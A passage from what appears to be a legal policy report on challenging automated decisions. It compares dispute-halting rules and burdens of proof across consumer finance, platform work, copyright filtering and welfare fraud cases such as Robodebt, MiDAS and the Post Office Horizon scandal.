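If someone takes $600 from a customer's bank account electronically, the money is gone and there is no collection to halt. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the federal rules known as Regulation E instead provide for *provisional credit*, a temporary refund while the bank investigates. The customer can report the transfer by telephone within 60 days of the statement that shows it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate. If it needs longer, it must put the money back, minus up to $50 in some cases, and may take 45 days in total, or 90 for certain transactions such as debit card purchases in shops. If the bank asks the customer to confirm the report in writing and she does not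 do so within ten business days, it can take the extra time without crediting her.

If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back, but it must explain its finding and tell her she can ask for the documents it relied on. For five business days it must also honour cheques and standing payments that the credit would have covered, so that the reversal doesn't immediately make her rent payment bounce. If the dispute goes to court, the bank must prove that she authorised the transfer, or that she meets the conditions for bearing part of the loss. Courts can award triple damages against a bank that neither credited her in time nor investigated in good faith.

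This comes closer than anything else in the four statutes to the last row of the table at the start of the report, where the deciding body both waits and proves its case. Its main gap is fraud in which the victim sends the money herself, because a transfer that a stranger tricked her into making generally counts as authorised. It also doesn't cover the missing sofa, since the buyer meant to pay for it.

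The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies if the card issuer reports the $600 to a credit bureau as an unpaid debt. She can dispute the entry, and the bureau must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, or 45 if she sends more information during the investigation. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify, so an entry can be removed without proof that it is wrong, much as an unconfirmed decision lapses under a lapse rule. The bureau can restore a deleted entry only if the company that supplied it certifies that it is accurate, and must then tell her. But the act does not halt use of the entry during the investigation, so a landlord who checks her credit in that time still sees the debt.

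If the issuer passes the debt to a collection agency, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 gives her 30 days from the collector's notice to dispute it in writing. The collector must then stop collecting until it sends her verification. It has no deadline for sending it, which helps her, because a collector without records can't resume collecting. The dispute doesn't cancel the debt, however, so another collector may buy it and write to her again.

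The rule's weak point is its low standard for verification. In *Chaudhry v. Gallerizzo* (1999), a federal appeals court required only written confirmation from the collector that the creditor claims the amount. A collector can meet that standard by copying the wrong figure again from the same database. Anyone who borrows this rule should require a document independent of the disputed record, such as the signed agreement or the delivery note.

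| Statute | What the person must do | What waits | The company's deadline | If the facts stay unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Billing Act | Write within 60 days of the statement | Collection of the disputed sum and bad credit reports about it | Two billing cycles, at most 90 days | The issuer loses a lawsuit over whether she authorised the charge |
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act | Telephone or write within 60 days of the statement | The customer's loss, because the bank refunds her provisionally | Ten business days, or 45 to 90 days with a refund | The bank loses a lawsuit over whether she authorised the transfer |
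| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Dispute the entry | Nothing | Usually 30 days | The bureau deletes the entry |
| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act | Write within 30 days of the collector's notice | Collection of the disputed debt | None | The collector may not resume until it sends verification |

### Compliance and abuse

Some companies have automated the investigation of disputes. During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in several American states. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found in 2022 that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations of disputed transactions with an automated fraud filter that relied on a few crude flags. People who reported a theft could have their claim rejected and their account frozen. The CFPB and a second regulator fined the bank $225 million. Regulation E already required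 the bank to investigate and to credit people provisionally, so the case shows that a company can meet a deadline by using a second automated system to justify the first one's decisions.

Apple and Goldman Sachs failed at an earlier stage. In 2024 the CFPB ordered them to pay more than $89 million over the Apple Card. Apple built the card's app, and Goldman Sachs was the lender. Apple let customers report a disputed charge by message, then asked them to complete another form. If they didn't complete it, Apple failed to send the dispute to Goldman Sachs, and the investigation required by law never began. A statute should therefore start the halt when the customer first disputes the charge through any channel the company offers, even if the company wants more details later.

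Credit bureaus have a mixed record of correcting errors. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found an error that might matter, and about 21%, or roughly four in five of those who found one, got a bureau to change something. Yet the CFPB reported in 2022 that the three main bureaus had granted relief in under 2% of the complaints it examined for 2021, down from almost 25% in 2019. The FTC and CFPB figures are not directly comparable, because the study's participants had help and the complaints came from people who had chosen to go to a regulator. But the fall between 2019 and 2021 more likely reflects a change in how the bureaus handled complaints than such a sharp improvement in the accuracy of credit reports.

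The FTC found in 2013 that consumers disputed 3.2% of the debts that large debt buyers tried to collect, and that the buyers reported verifying only about half of the disputed debts. Collection should have stopped on the rest, or about 1,600 of every 100,000 debts. Most debtors did not object, even though they could halt collection for free by letter. The low challenge rate is less reassuring if many people threw the notice away or didn't understand it.

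Some buyers abuse these rules by keeping the goods and disputing the charge, and credit repair firms abuse them by sending bureaus large batches of disputes about accurate entries. There is no good independent figure for how many disputes are dishonest, and the highest estimates tend to come from companies that sell fraud prevention. Congress lets the bureaus reject a dispute as frivolous, but they must tell the consumer why within five business days, so an honest person can at least try again.

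### Uber's automatic deactivations

None of these statutes applies when an app closes a worker's account. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for leaving such decisions to software. The case concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

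Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers they flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the examples of drivers suspected of taking detours to raise the fare or of accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary block and, the Dutch regulator found, to permanent removal if the ratings stayed low.

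The authority relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by machines, and on Article 13, which requires organisations to inform people about such decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, gives the reasoning on Article 22: no human took part in the deactivations, and a driver without an account cannot earn. On Article 13, Newman (2026) reports in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* that drivers received too little information about the reasons to understand and challenge their deactivation.

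Uber disputes much of this. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said it had discontinued the policies years ago and now offers human reviews and appeals. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 it deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

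The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason, and leaves out everyone the systems suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own total, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, so outsiders cannot check how small the group was. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of some €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4%, and its size is not based on a count of drivers.

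Press accounts differ slightly on Uber's position on permanent removals. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that the company says it "no longer" makes them by software alone, which would imply that it once did. Sterling and Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, report a flat denial. A court will probably have to settle the point. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a similar defence in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud, and considered the human part in those decisions little more than symbolic.

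The fine does not establish that the flags were wrong, and some of the drivers may have taken detours. Article 22 penalizes the lack of human involvement whether or not a driver took a detour, and it does not require Uber to prove that he did. A driver who wants to recover lost earnings has to bring a separate claim. Sterling reports that, several years after the events, PersonalData.io, the Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

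### The halt that protects Uber

Uber does not have to pay while it contests the fine. As the last section explained, a challenge to a Dutch administrative decision does not normally suspend it. Dekker (2020), in *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, a letter from the minister for legal protection to parliament, contrasts this with criminal law, where an appeal does suspend the decision. Fines by the data protection authority are an exception. The notice at the end of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit boete ICS* (2024), which fined a credit card company €150,000, cites Article 38 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR, under which an objection suspends the fine. The authority collects only once its decision is final.

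Article 38 still applies. The Dutch parliament amended the implementing act in 2026, but the official text of the changes, Staatsblad's *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (2026), does not change that article. Euronews (2024) reported that Uber's appeal against an earlier fine of €290 million suspended the fine until a final decision. Uber estimated that the process could take up to four years, according to Linkomies in *Uber to appeal Dutch DPA fine of €290m on data transfers*.

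The amended act also protects a company's reputation. The authority must wait ten working days before it publishes a sanction. If the company asks a court for interim relief, the authority must hold off until the judge rules or the company withdraws the request. These provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, so they did not protect Uber, whose fine became public four days after the decision.

Uber got an automatic halt on a fine of €825 million without having to show hardship or a good case, while its drivers lost their income as soon as the software flagged them. A driver who earns €120 a day would lose €1,200 before anyone looked at the route if the system suspended him for ten days over a detour that added €8 to a fare. Uber describes suspensions as usually brief, but even a one-day suspension would cost him fifteen times the disputed sum.

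The Dutch rule is defensible for fines. A fine, like other fixed debts, can wait for the court, and one that turns out to be wrong should not have done damage in the meantime. The concern about damage applies at least as strongly to the driver, who has fewer savings than Uber. His case differs because he could put passengers and the company at risk if he really is dishonest, which is a reason to write a careful exception.

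### Human decisions and advance notice for platform workers

The EU has since regulated deactivations directly. European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is partly meant to promote human oversight where software manages workers. According to National Law Review, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the people who oversee the system need the competence, training and authority to override it. This also applies to temporary suspensions, so a company could not defend an automatic block because it was temporary.

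Article 11 of the directive requires the platform to give the worker written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. If he asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it, or pay adequate compensation if correction is no longer possible. The article does not cover workers who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation generally requires a platform to give a business 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending its service to that business altogether.

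The directive therefore requires a person to confirm a decision but does not halt the decision when the worker challenges it. An employee of the platform may confirm the detour flag and close the driver's account five minutes later, and the driver may then wait two weeks for a reply. The directive shifts the burden of proof on employment status, but not on whether the driver took the detour. Where the facts suggest that the platform controls its workers, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

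Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2831*, 2024). In a country that has not done so, a driver generally cannot invoke the directive against a private company in court and has to rely on the GDPR instead.

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, in force since January 2025, comes closer to combining the two devices. The company must normally give a worker 14 days' notice before deactivation, along with the records behind the decision. It must investigate fairly, provide human review, and show that the worker more likely than not broke a reasonable rule (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). It may not rely on average customer ratings alone, which would rule out one of the practices in the Uber case.

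The worker has 90 days to challenge the deactivation, and the company has 14 days to answer. If a courier receives notice on 1 March and objects the next day, his account closes on 15 March and the company's answer is due by 16 March. He can keep working for most of the dispute, but only because he objected at once. A drafter could fix this by requiring the account to stay open until the company answers. If the courier earns $100 a day, the 14-day notice period is worth $1,400 to him, and the company loses nothing if he does his job during that time.

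The ordinance's enforcement is weaker than its text. Until June 2027, the city's labour office checks only whether companies follow the procedure, so a company can send proper notices with poor reasons. After that, the office can begin to examine whether the deactivations were justified.

### Keeping uploads online in Germany

When a platform's filter removes a video, the uploader wants it back online, a third party such as a record company may want it kept off, and the platform mainly wants to avoid a lawsuit from either. The platform has good reason to block whenever it is unsure, because waiting could make it liable and blocking does it almost no harm.

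Germany's act on the copyright liability of online platforms, in force since August 2021, defines a group of uploads as *presumably permitted*. Platforms must keep these uploads online until a complaint about them is decided. Such an upload must contain less than half of another person's work and combine it with other material. It must also either use only a small amount of the work or carry the user's declaration that the law allows the use, as it does for quotation and parody. A small amount is up to 15 seconds of film or music, 160 characters of text, or 125 kilobytes of an image, in a use that earns no significant income.

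Suppose a student posts a film of her cat with 12 seconds of a pop song. The filter recognises the song, but the platform has to leave the film up and tell the record company, which can complain. If it does, the platform must hear both sides, and an impartial human must decide within a week. Until the decision, the platform is not liable under copyright law for showing the film. That exemption is the part of the act most worth copying, because a company should not have to pay damages for a delay the law requires.

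The limits are crude, since a sixteen-second clip of a song hardly differs from a fifteen-second one. But a computer can reliably measure the length of a clip, and it cannot reliably recognise parody. The act uses computers to measure length and leaves the judgement to a person. Someone who uploads a whole film does not get this protection.

The act makes an exception for *trusted rightsholders*, such as a record company that has proved reliable in earlier complaints. If a person at the company has examined the upload and declares both that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the upload online would significantly harm sales of the work, the platform must block the upload immediately until it has decided the complaint. The act treats live sport separately because a match loses most of its value within hours. If a rightsholder repeatedly makes false claims, the platform must exclude it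 from the procedure for a time, and users who repeatedly make false declarations lose the right to make them.

American copyright law takes the opposite approach. To keep its protection from liability, a platform removes material when it receives a formal notice. If the uploader objects, the platform waits at least ten business days before restoring the material, and leaves it down if the claimant sues. The student's cat video would be offline for at least two weeks even if the record company had no case, and a film about this Sunday's election would stay offline until after the vote.

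### Exceptions for fraud and safety

A general exception for suspected fraud would leave both Uber's drivers and the mother with the airline tickets unprotected. An exception for safety can be almost as broad if a company applies it to poor ratings or late deliveries.

Seattle has a narrower exception, which lets a company deactivate a worker without the 14 days' notice for egregious misconduct such as assault, threats and deliberate theft. This still includes some frauds, and the company is the first to judge whether a case qualifies. The German exception has a better safeguard because a named party has to examine the case in person and state what harm would follow from waiting. A deactivation rule could require a company employee to do the same.

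When the risk is purely financial, the company can often restrict the transaction instead of the account. Uber could hold back the disputed €8 and let the driver keep working, just as a card issuer counts a disputed $600 against the credit limit without cancelling the card. If Uber suspects many false trips, it could delay paying for trips of that kind. Closing the account makes sense only if the losses would continue despite these restrictions, for example because someone has stolen the driver's login.

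A clause along these lines would cover both situations:

"The company may suspend an account before an employee confirms the suspension only to prevent physical harm, or a financial loss that it cannot prevent by restricting the disputed transaction. Within 24 hours, an employee with authority to lift the suspension must record the specific evidence for it, other than the automated flag. The suspension ends after 72 hours unless that employee confirms it. If the employee does not confirm it, the company must pay the person's average earnings for the period of the suspension."

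The number of hours allowed is a matter of judgement, and an accusation of assault may take more than three days to investigate. The payment does more than the time limit to keep the exception narrow. If a company suspends 1,000 drivers for three days each and 200 of the suspensions prove unfounded, it owes €72,000 at €120 a day, or €72 for every suspension it ordered. That is worth paying to protect a passenger in danger, but not to suspend a driver over an €8 detour.

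The statute also needs a provision for banks, because laws against money laundering can forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her, so it may be unable to tell her why it froze her account. In such cases, the provision should let a regulator or judge see the evidence in her place and release money for rent and food while the inquiry continues.

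## Making the deciding body prove its case

When a halt ends, a reviewer has to decide who was right. A statute that says only "the agency bears the burden of proof" gives the reviewer too little guidance. The drafter also has to specify which facts the agency must prove, who produces evidence first, how sure the reviewer must be, and whether the computer's output counts as evidence.

### Which facts the agency has to prove

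When the agency stops the mother's benefit, it relies on its data (the three outward tickets were hers), its system (most people it flags have moved) and a legal condition (she no longer lives in the country). It can easily prove the data because the airline will confirm the tickets, but she admits that she flew out. She denies that she moved, so the statute should require the agency to prove the facts that end her entitlement.

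The data and the software then matter only if the agency relies on them. If it finds a rental contract in Spain and a Spanish doctor who has treated the children all year, it can win without mentioning the program, and nobody has to inspect the code. If it has only the program's flag, it should have to show that the data are right and how often such flags are wrong.

The opposite rule would require the mother to show that the whole system is defective. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned that this requirement would make challenges much harder and give public authorities further protection. The requirement would also be irrelevant to her case, because a program can be right about most families and still miss her coach journey.

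### Who produces evidence first, and who loses

The agency should present its evidence first, because it knows why it stopped the payments and the mother cannot answer a record she has not seen. If the letter includes the three ticket records, she can reply that the family came home by coach and send whatever evidence she has, such as the coach ticket or a bank statement showing purchases near her home. Her burden of producing evidence should be light enough that her own signed account meets it.

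The statute should also specify what happens if she doesn't reply. The agency must still be able to decide the case, or people could block a decision by ignoring their post. But it should decide on the evidence it already has, without counting her silence as further evidence that she moved. People also fail to reply because they have changed address or didn't understand the letter.

If the reviewer is still in doubt after both sides have produced their evidence, the agency should lose. How much doubt it takes depends on the standard of proof, and one can derive a sensible standard from the harm of each mistake, as the American law professor John Kaplan showed in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Let *p* be the probability that the family has moved, *W* the harm of wrongly ending the benefit for good, and *C* the harm of wrongly continuing it. Ending it has an expected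 harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and continuing it has an expected harm of *p* × *C*. The agency should therefore end the benefit only if:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *C*)

If wrongly ending the benefit and wrongly continuing it are equally harmful, the standard of proof is 50%, the ordinary "more likely than not". If wrongly ending it is three times as harmful, the standard is 75%, and if nine times, 90%. A penalty for fraud deserves a higher standard than the loss of a benefit because it also brings a fine and damages the person's reputation. A reviewer who is 60% sure that the family left could then end the benefit without also penalizing the mother for fraud.

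### What a fraud flag proves

Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent, and an agency's system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, the system flags 180 of the 200 fraudulent ones and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. Of the 670 flagged claims, 180, or about 27%, are fraudulent. The flag alone therefore cannot meet even the ordinary standard of proof, which requires the agency to show that fraud is more likely than not.

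The agency could truthfully describe this system as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly. That figure mostly reflects the honest people it doesn't flag. The reviewer needs to know what share of the flagged people are guilty, which depends heavily on how common fraud is.

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Share of honest people wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
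|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 8% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 2% | 48% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |

The same software can thus meet the ordinary standard in an office where 10% of claims are fraudulent and fall far short where 2% are. A vendor's test results from another country are weak evidence of how accurate the flags will be here.

A weak flag can still contribute to proof. In the original example, the odds are 180 to 490 that a flagged person is guilty. Suppose an investigator then finds a bank record of a kind ten times as common among fraudsters as among honest claimants. The odds become 1,800 to 490, a probability of 79%. This works only if the bank record is independent of the flag, so a second program that reads the same faulty wage file adds nothing.

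People who dispute a flag may also differ from those who don't. If half of the 490 honest people object and a tenth of the 180 guilty ones do, the reviewer sees 245 honest people and 18 guilty ones, so about 7% of the challengers are guilty. A halt would narrow the gap between the two groups' objection rates by giving guilty people a reason to object too.

Even a flag that is usually right may not be enough to justify a ruling against a particular person. *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, gives the example of a rodeo with a thousand spectators, only 499 of whom paid. If the organisers sue a spectator at random, it is slightly more likely than not that he climbed the fence. Most people think he should not lose on that evidence, because it applies equally to the 499 who paid. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, 61% of the flagged families were ineligible,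 so a court that accepted statistics alone could have ruled against all of them, including the 39% who were eligible. A drafter can prevent this by allowing the flag as evidence but requiring at least one further piece of evidence about the particular person.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and treated a rough calculation as proof of debt unless the person disproved it. According to the Royal Commission's overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that welfare recipients declared with those that employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, it used large mismatches to pick about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. Under Robodebt, the department planned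 to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible.

Benefits depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but employers often reported only a total for the year, which the system divided evenly. Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. The system divides the $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $500 in each. Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, it calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total, and adds a 10% penalty, even though she owes nothing.

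She could escape the debt by going online and entering her real fortnightly income. But the debts went back as much as five years, and the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and it wrote to former recipients at addresses they might have left years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some who responded confirmed that the annual total was correct, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it.

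The department knew enough to stop. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the finding that, on the pilot's results, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The excerpts also describe how the department defended averaging to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The department said that averaging was the best available evidence and that it used it only where people had not taken the chance to provide information. But a lack of better evidence doesn't make an average proof of a debt, because an agency that knows only a student's annual income doesn't know what she earned in March.

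Australian law had not put the burden of proof on recipients. In its submissions for a test case, Victoria Legal Aid pointed out that under the Social Security Act a debt could arise "if, and only if" the person had not been entitled to the money. The department could also compel others to produce the bank statements and payslips it was demanding from recipients, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In practice, the department reversed the burden by issuing the debt first and leaving people to object. After 28 days without a repayment arrangement, it began deducting the money from current recipients' benefits. It also took tax refunds, mostly through automatically generated orders.

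The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that the debts were accurate because the department had averaged income, while in 114 it accepted averaging in the circumstances. The department therefore failed in 79% of these cases. But they amount to only about one case for every 800 people with a Robodebt, and the department did not change the scheme in response. A burden of proof that applies only on appeal protects very few people, so the statute should require the agency to have its proof before it sends the demand.

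In the test case, the department had asked Deanna Amato for about $2,750. After she sued, it obtained her actual pay records and recalculated the debt at $1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income was not a valid basis for the original debt.

A class action followed. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It had promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and it agreed to pay another $112 million. The court declared that a debt was invalid if the department had relied solely on averaging, without other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly amount. This is a good model for a rule on machine output. An average is reasonable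 evidence of what someone on a steady salary earned, but the agency should first have to show that the salary was steady.

The class action also shows how much proof depends on access to documents. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never received. Two claimants applied to appeal against the settlement, which led to a new one. Beach (2026) approved it in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. The claimants now alleged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, but no court tried the allegation because the case settled. If 433,000 people with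 experienced lawyers could not get the documents in an ordinary lawsuit, one person disputing a $2,600 debt is unlikely to.

The new settlement is more careful about who must prove what. People whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without evidence. Those who received a demand but never paid can get $1,000 if they show it harmed them, and anyone claiming a larger sum has to document it.

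The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) condemned the "sheer unreasonableness" of making people reconstruct earnings from as long as five years before. It recommended opening the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts, and restoring a six-year limit on debt recovery. It also wanted the agency to stop recovery while a person disputes a debt, unless a statute expressly allows it to continue. None of its 57 recommendations would write a burden of proof into law, perhaps because the existing law already required the department to establish the debt. A drafter should still state the burden expressly, since officials ignored it for four years when it was only implied.

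### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged income, and it accused people of fraud. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. The system could spread a quarter's wages over every week of the quarter, so a man who lost his job in February would seem to have been earning in March, when he claimed benefits.

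MiDAS sent such people a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. They had ten days to answer. The agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. If someone did not answer, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any employee reading the file. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times their value and interest of 12% a year. Someone who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest. To collect, the agency took tax refunds and part of people's wages.

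The agency later reviewed a first batch of 22,427 automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. The error rate was about 85% in the full set of 40,195 from the system's first two years. The rate was 44% where an employee had taken some part in the decision.

A better wage calculation would have prevented many of these errors, but it would not have proved fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is no evidence of intent, because people misread forms and employers make mistakes. The agency had to prove intent, but its system held no data on it, so the agency treated the claimant's silence as evidence. A drafter should list the elements of each accusation and ask what evidence the system could have for each one. If it could have no evidence of intent, the statute should not let the system make the accusation.

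The courts took years to provide a remedy, and a claimant whose wages the agency took in 2014 could have waited a decade for compensation. In 2019 a federal appeals court let a due process claim against agency officials continue, because the right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits was already well established. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people could sue the state for damages under its constitution. That October the state agreed to a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. It had already refunded about $21 million after its review.

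### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought the requirement caused pointless argument over routine records and was hard to satisfy for complex networks. Parliament voted in 1999 to repeal section 69, and the older common-law presumption about machines then applied to computers.

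A defendant only has to point to some evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and the prosecution must then prove that the system was reliable. But the best evidence of faults is usually in error logs that the defendant does not have and may not know about.

The Post Office scandal exposed this weakness. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. By 2015 more than 900 had been convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these cases.

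Civil courts could be just as hard on sub-postmasters. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He had repeatedly reported the unexplained losses and blamed the Horizon computer system. The judge held that, because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to Horizon's internal records. He lost in 2007 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs.

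In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 subpostmasters in 2021. It criticised the Post Office for effectively reversing the burden of proof, by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove that no money was missing. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions.

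The presumption was only part of the cause. The Post Office withheld information about known bugs, which an honest prosecutor would have disclosed under the existing rules, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. But the presumption made it easier to convict people without testing the software, and it gave the Post Office less reason to look for faults.

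A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a replacement in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). Whoever relies on a system would first disclose its known errors, its security standards and any audits. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. This avoids the main problem with section 69, because a party relying on a well-kept system would need little more than its existing records. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It wanted to separate complex software such as Horizon from everyday digital evidence such as text messages and breathalyser readings, so that reform would not reopen thousands of routine cases.

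A statute on automated decisions can deal with the problem in disputes under it by adding one sentence: "No court or reviewer may presume that the deciding body's system worked correctly." The deciding body can still prove that its system did.

### How four countries divide the burden

Two of the cases in the comparative study of eleven legal systems depend on proof. One is Mrs Lupin's tax demand, which includes a penalty for fraud. In the other, a program flags someone on unemployment benefit as a likely fraudster, and he must prove that he was unemployed or repay the benefit and pay a penalty. De Bellis reports how the experts expected courts to handle the evidence.

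| Country | Who must prove what | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The claimant must prove unemployment to keep the benefit, and the prosecution must prove fraud | The claimant can lose the money while remaining innocent of fraud |
| Estonia | The tax authority must prove that its decision is accurate | Automated orders are allowed only where a computer can verify the conditions |
| France | The tax authority and the taxpayer must each prove their own claims | The taxpayer can see the documents against her but not the code of a fraud-detection system |
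| China | The authority must prove its case in court, including that the algorithm is not biased | The burden applies only once someone sues |

In the German answer, a court would not cancel the demand for repayment if the man had no proof that he was out of work. But he is presumed innocent of the criminal charge that followed from the same flag, and the German expert thought a criminal court would exclude the algorithm's result as evidence altogether. The same expert expected the court to annul the notice demanding extra tax from Mrs Lupin because the authority had no evidence.

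It makes sense to demand stronger proof for an accusation than for a repayment. But the German rule on repayment would be harsh in a scheme like Robodebt, where people had to prove facts from years before. Unemployment is also hard to prove. The man can show that he registered as a jobseeker, but he has no document showing that he didn't work. An authority with access to payroll and tax records is better placed to check. The American and EU experts also thought that he would struggle without supporting evidence, so this weakness is not unique to Germany.

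The two sides have unequal access to evidence, so France's rule is less balanced than it sounds. French law normally entitles people to learn how an algorithm weighed the criteria in their case, but an exception for investigating offences would keep the source code from both Mrs Lupin and the man on unemployment benefit. This secrecy does little harm if the authority must prove its claim with other documents, but if the program's result can serve as proof, Mrs Lupin cannot test the main evidence against her.

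Chinese law goes furthest in the challenger's favour. In the benefit case, where most of the people flagged lack Chinese nationality, the expert predicts that the authority would have to disclose the system's parameters to rule out bias. However, the study found little sign of Chinese citizens obtaining such information in practice.

### Getting access to the tool in Idaho

Shifting the burden is less useful if the person cannot check the agency's proof. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action that began in 2012, concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The state's Medicaid programme used a computerised tool to set each person's care budget. When budgets fell, families asked how the tool worked, and the state refused to say because it considered the method a trade secret.

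The claimants' lawyers obtained the method through the lawsuit. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the claimants, the state had built its formula from past records but had to discard about two-thirds of them because of errors and missing information. In 2016 the court found the tool too unreliable for setting people's budgets. Even a careful explanation of one person's budget would not have revealed these problems.

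In 2023 the court went further. According to De Bellis, it ruled that people must have access to proprietary information about the assessment that feeds the budget tool, and that the state must make sure someone is available to help them challenge the outcome. They need this help because most families could do little with a scoring manual by themselves.

De Bellis cautions that American courts are less likely to find a due process violation if a system only flags people and lets them send documents before anything happens. Robodebt let people respond first, and hundreds of thousands still received false debts. Rights to respond and to see the tool help a person make her case, but the deciding body should still have to prove its case.

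### When the person holds the facts

The best argument against shifting the burden is that the person often knows things the agency cannot find out. The mother knows whether she came home, and a self-employed builder knows how much cash he took. If the agency must prove everything, someone can win by keeping quiet and throwing away the records.

General law often puts the burden on whoever has the information, which can favour either side. Sales gives the example of a group in the Bahamas that brought an environmental case and argued that having to put up money for the other side's costs would end the case. The group lost that point because only it knew whether its supporters could pay, and it had not said. By the same reasoning, Sales suggests that when there are signs of a systemic fault in an automated system, courts might require the authority to explain how the system works and what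 results it produces beyond the individual case. An authority could give that explanation and still be wrong about the mother.

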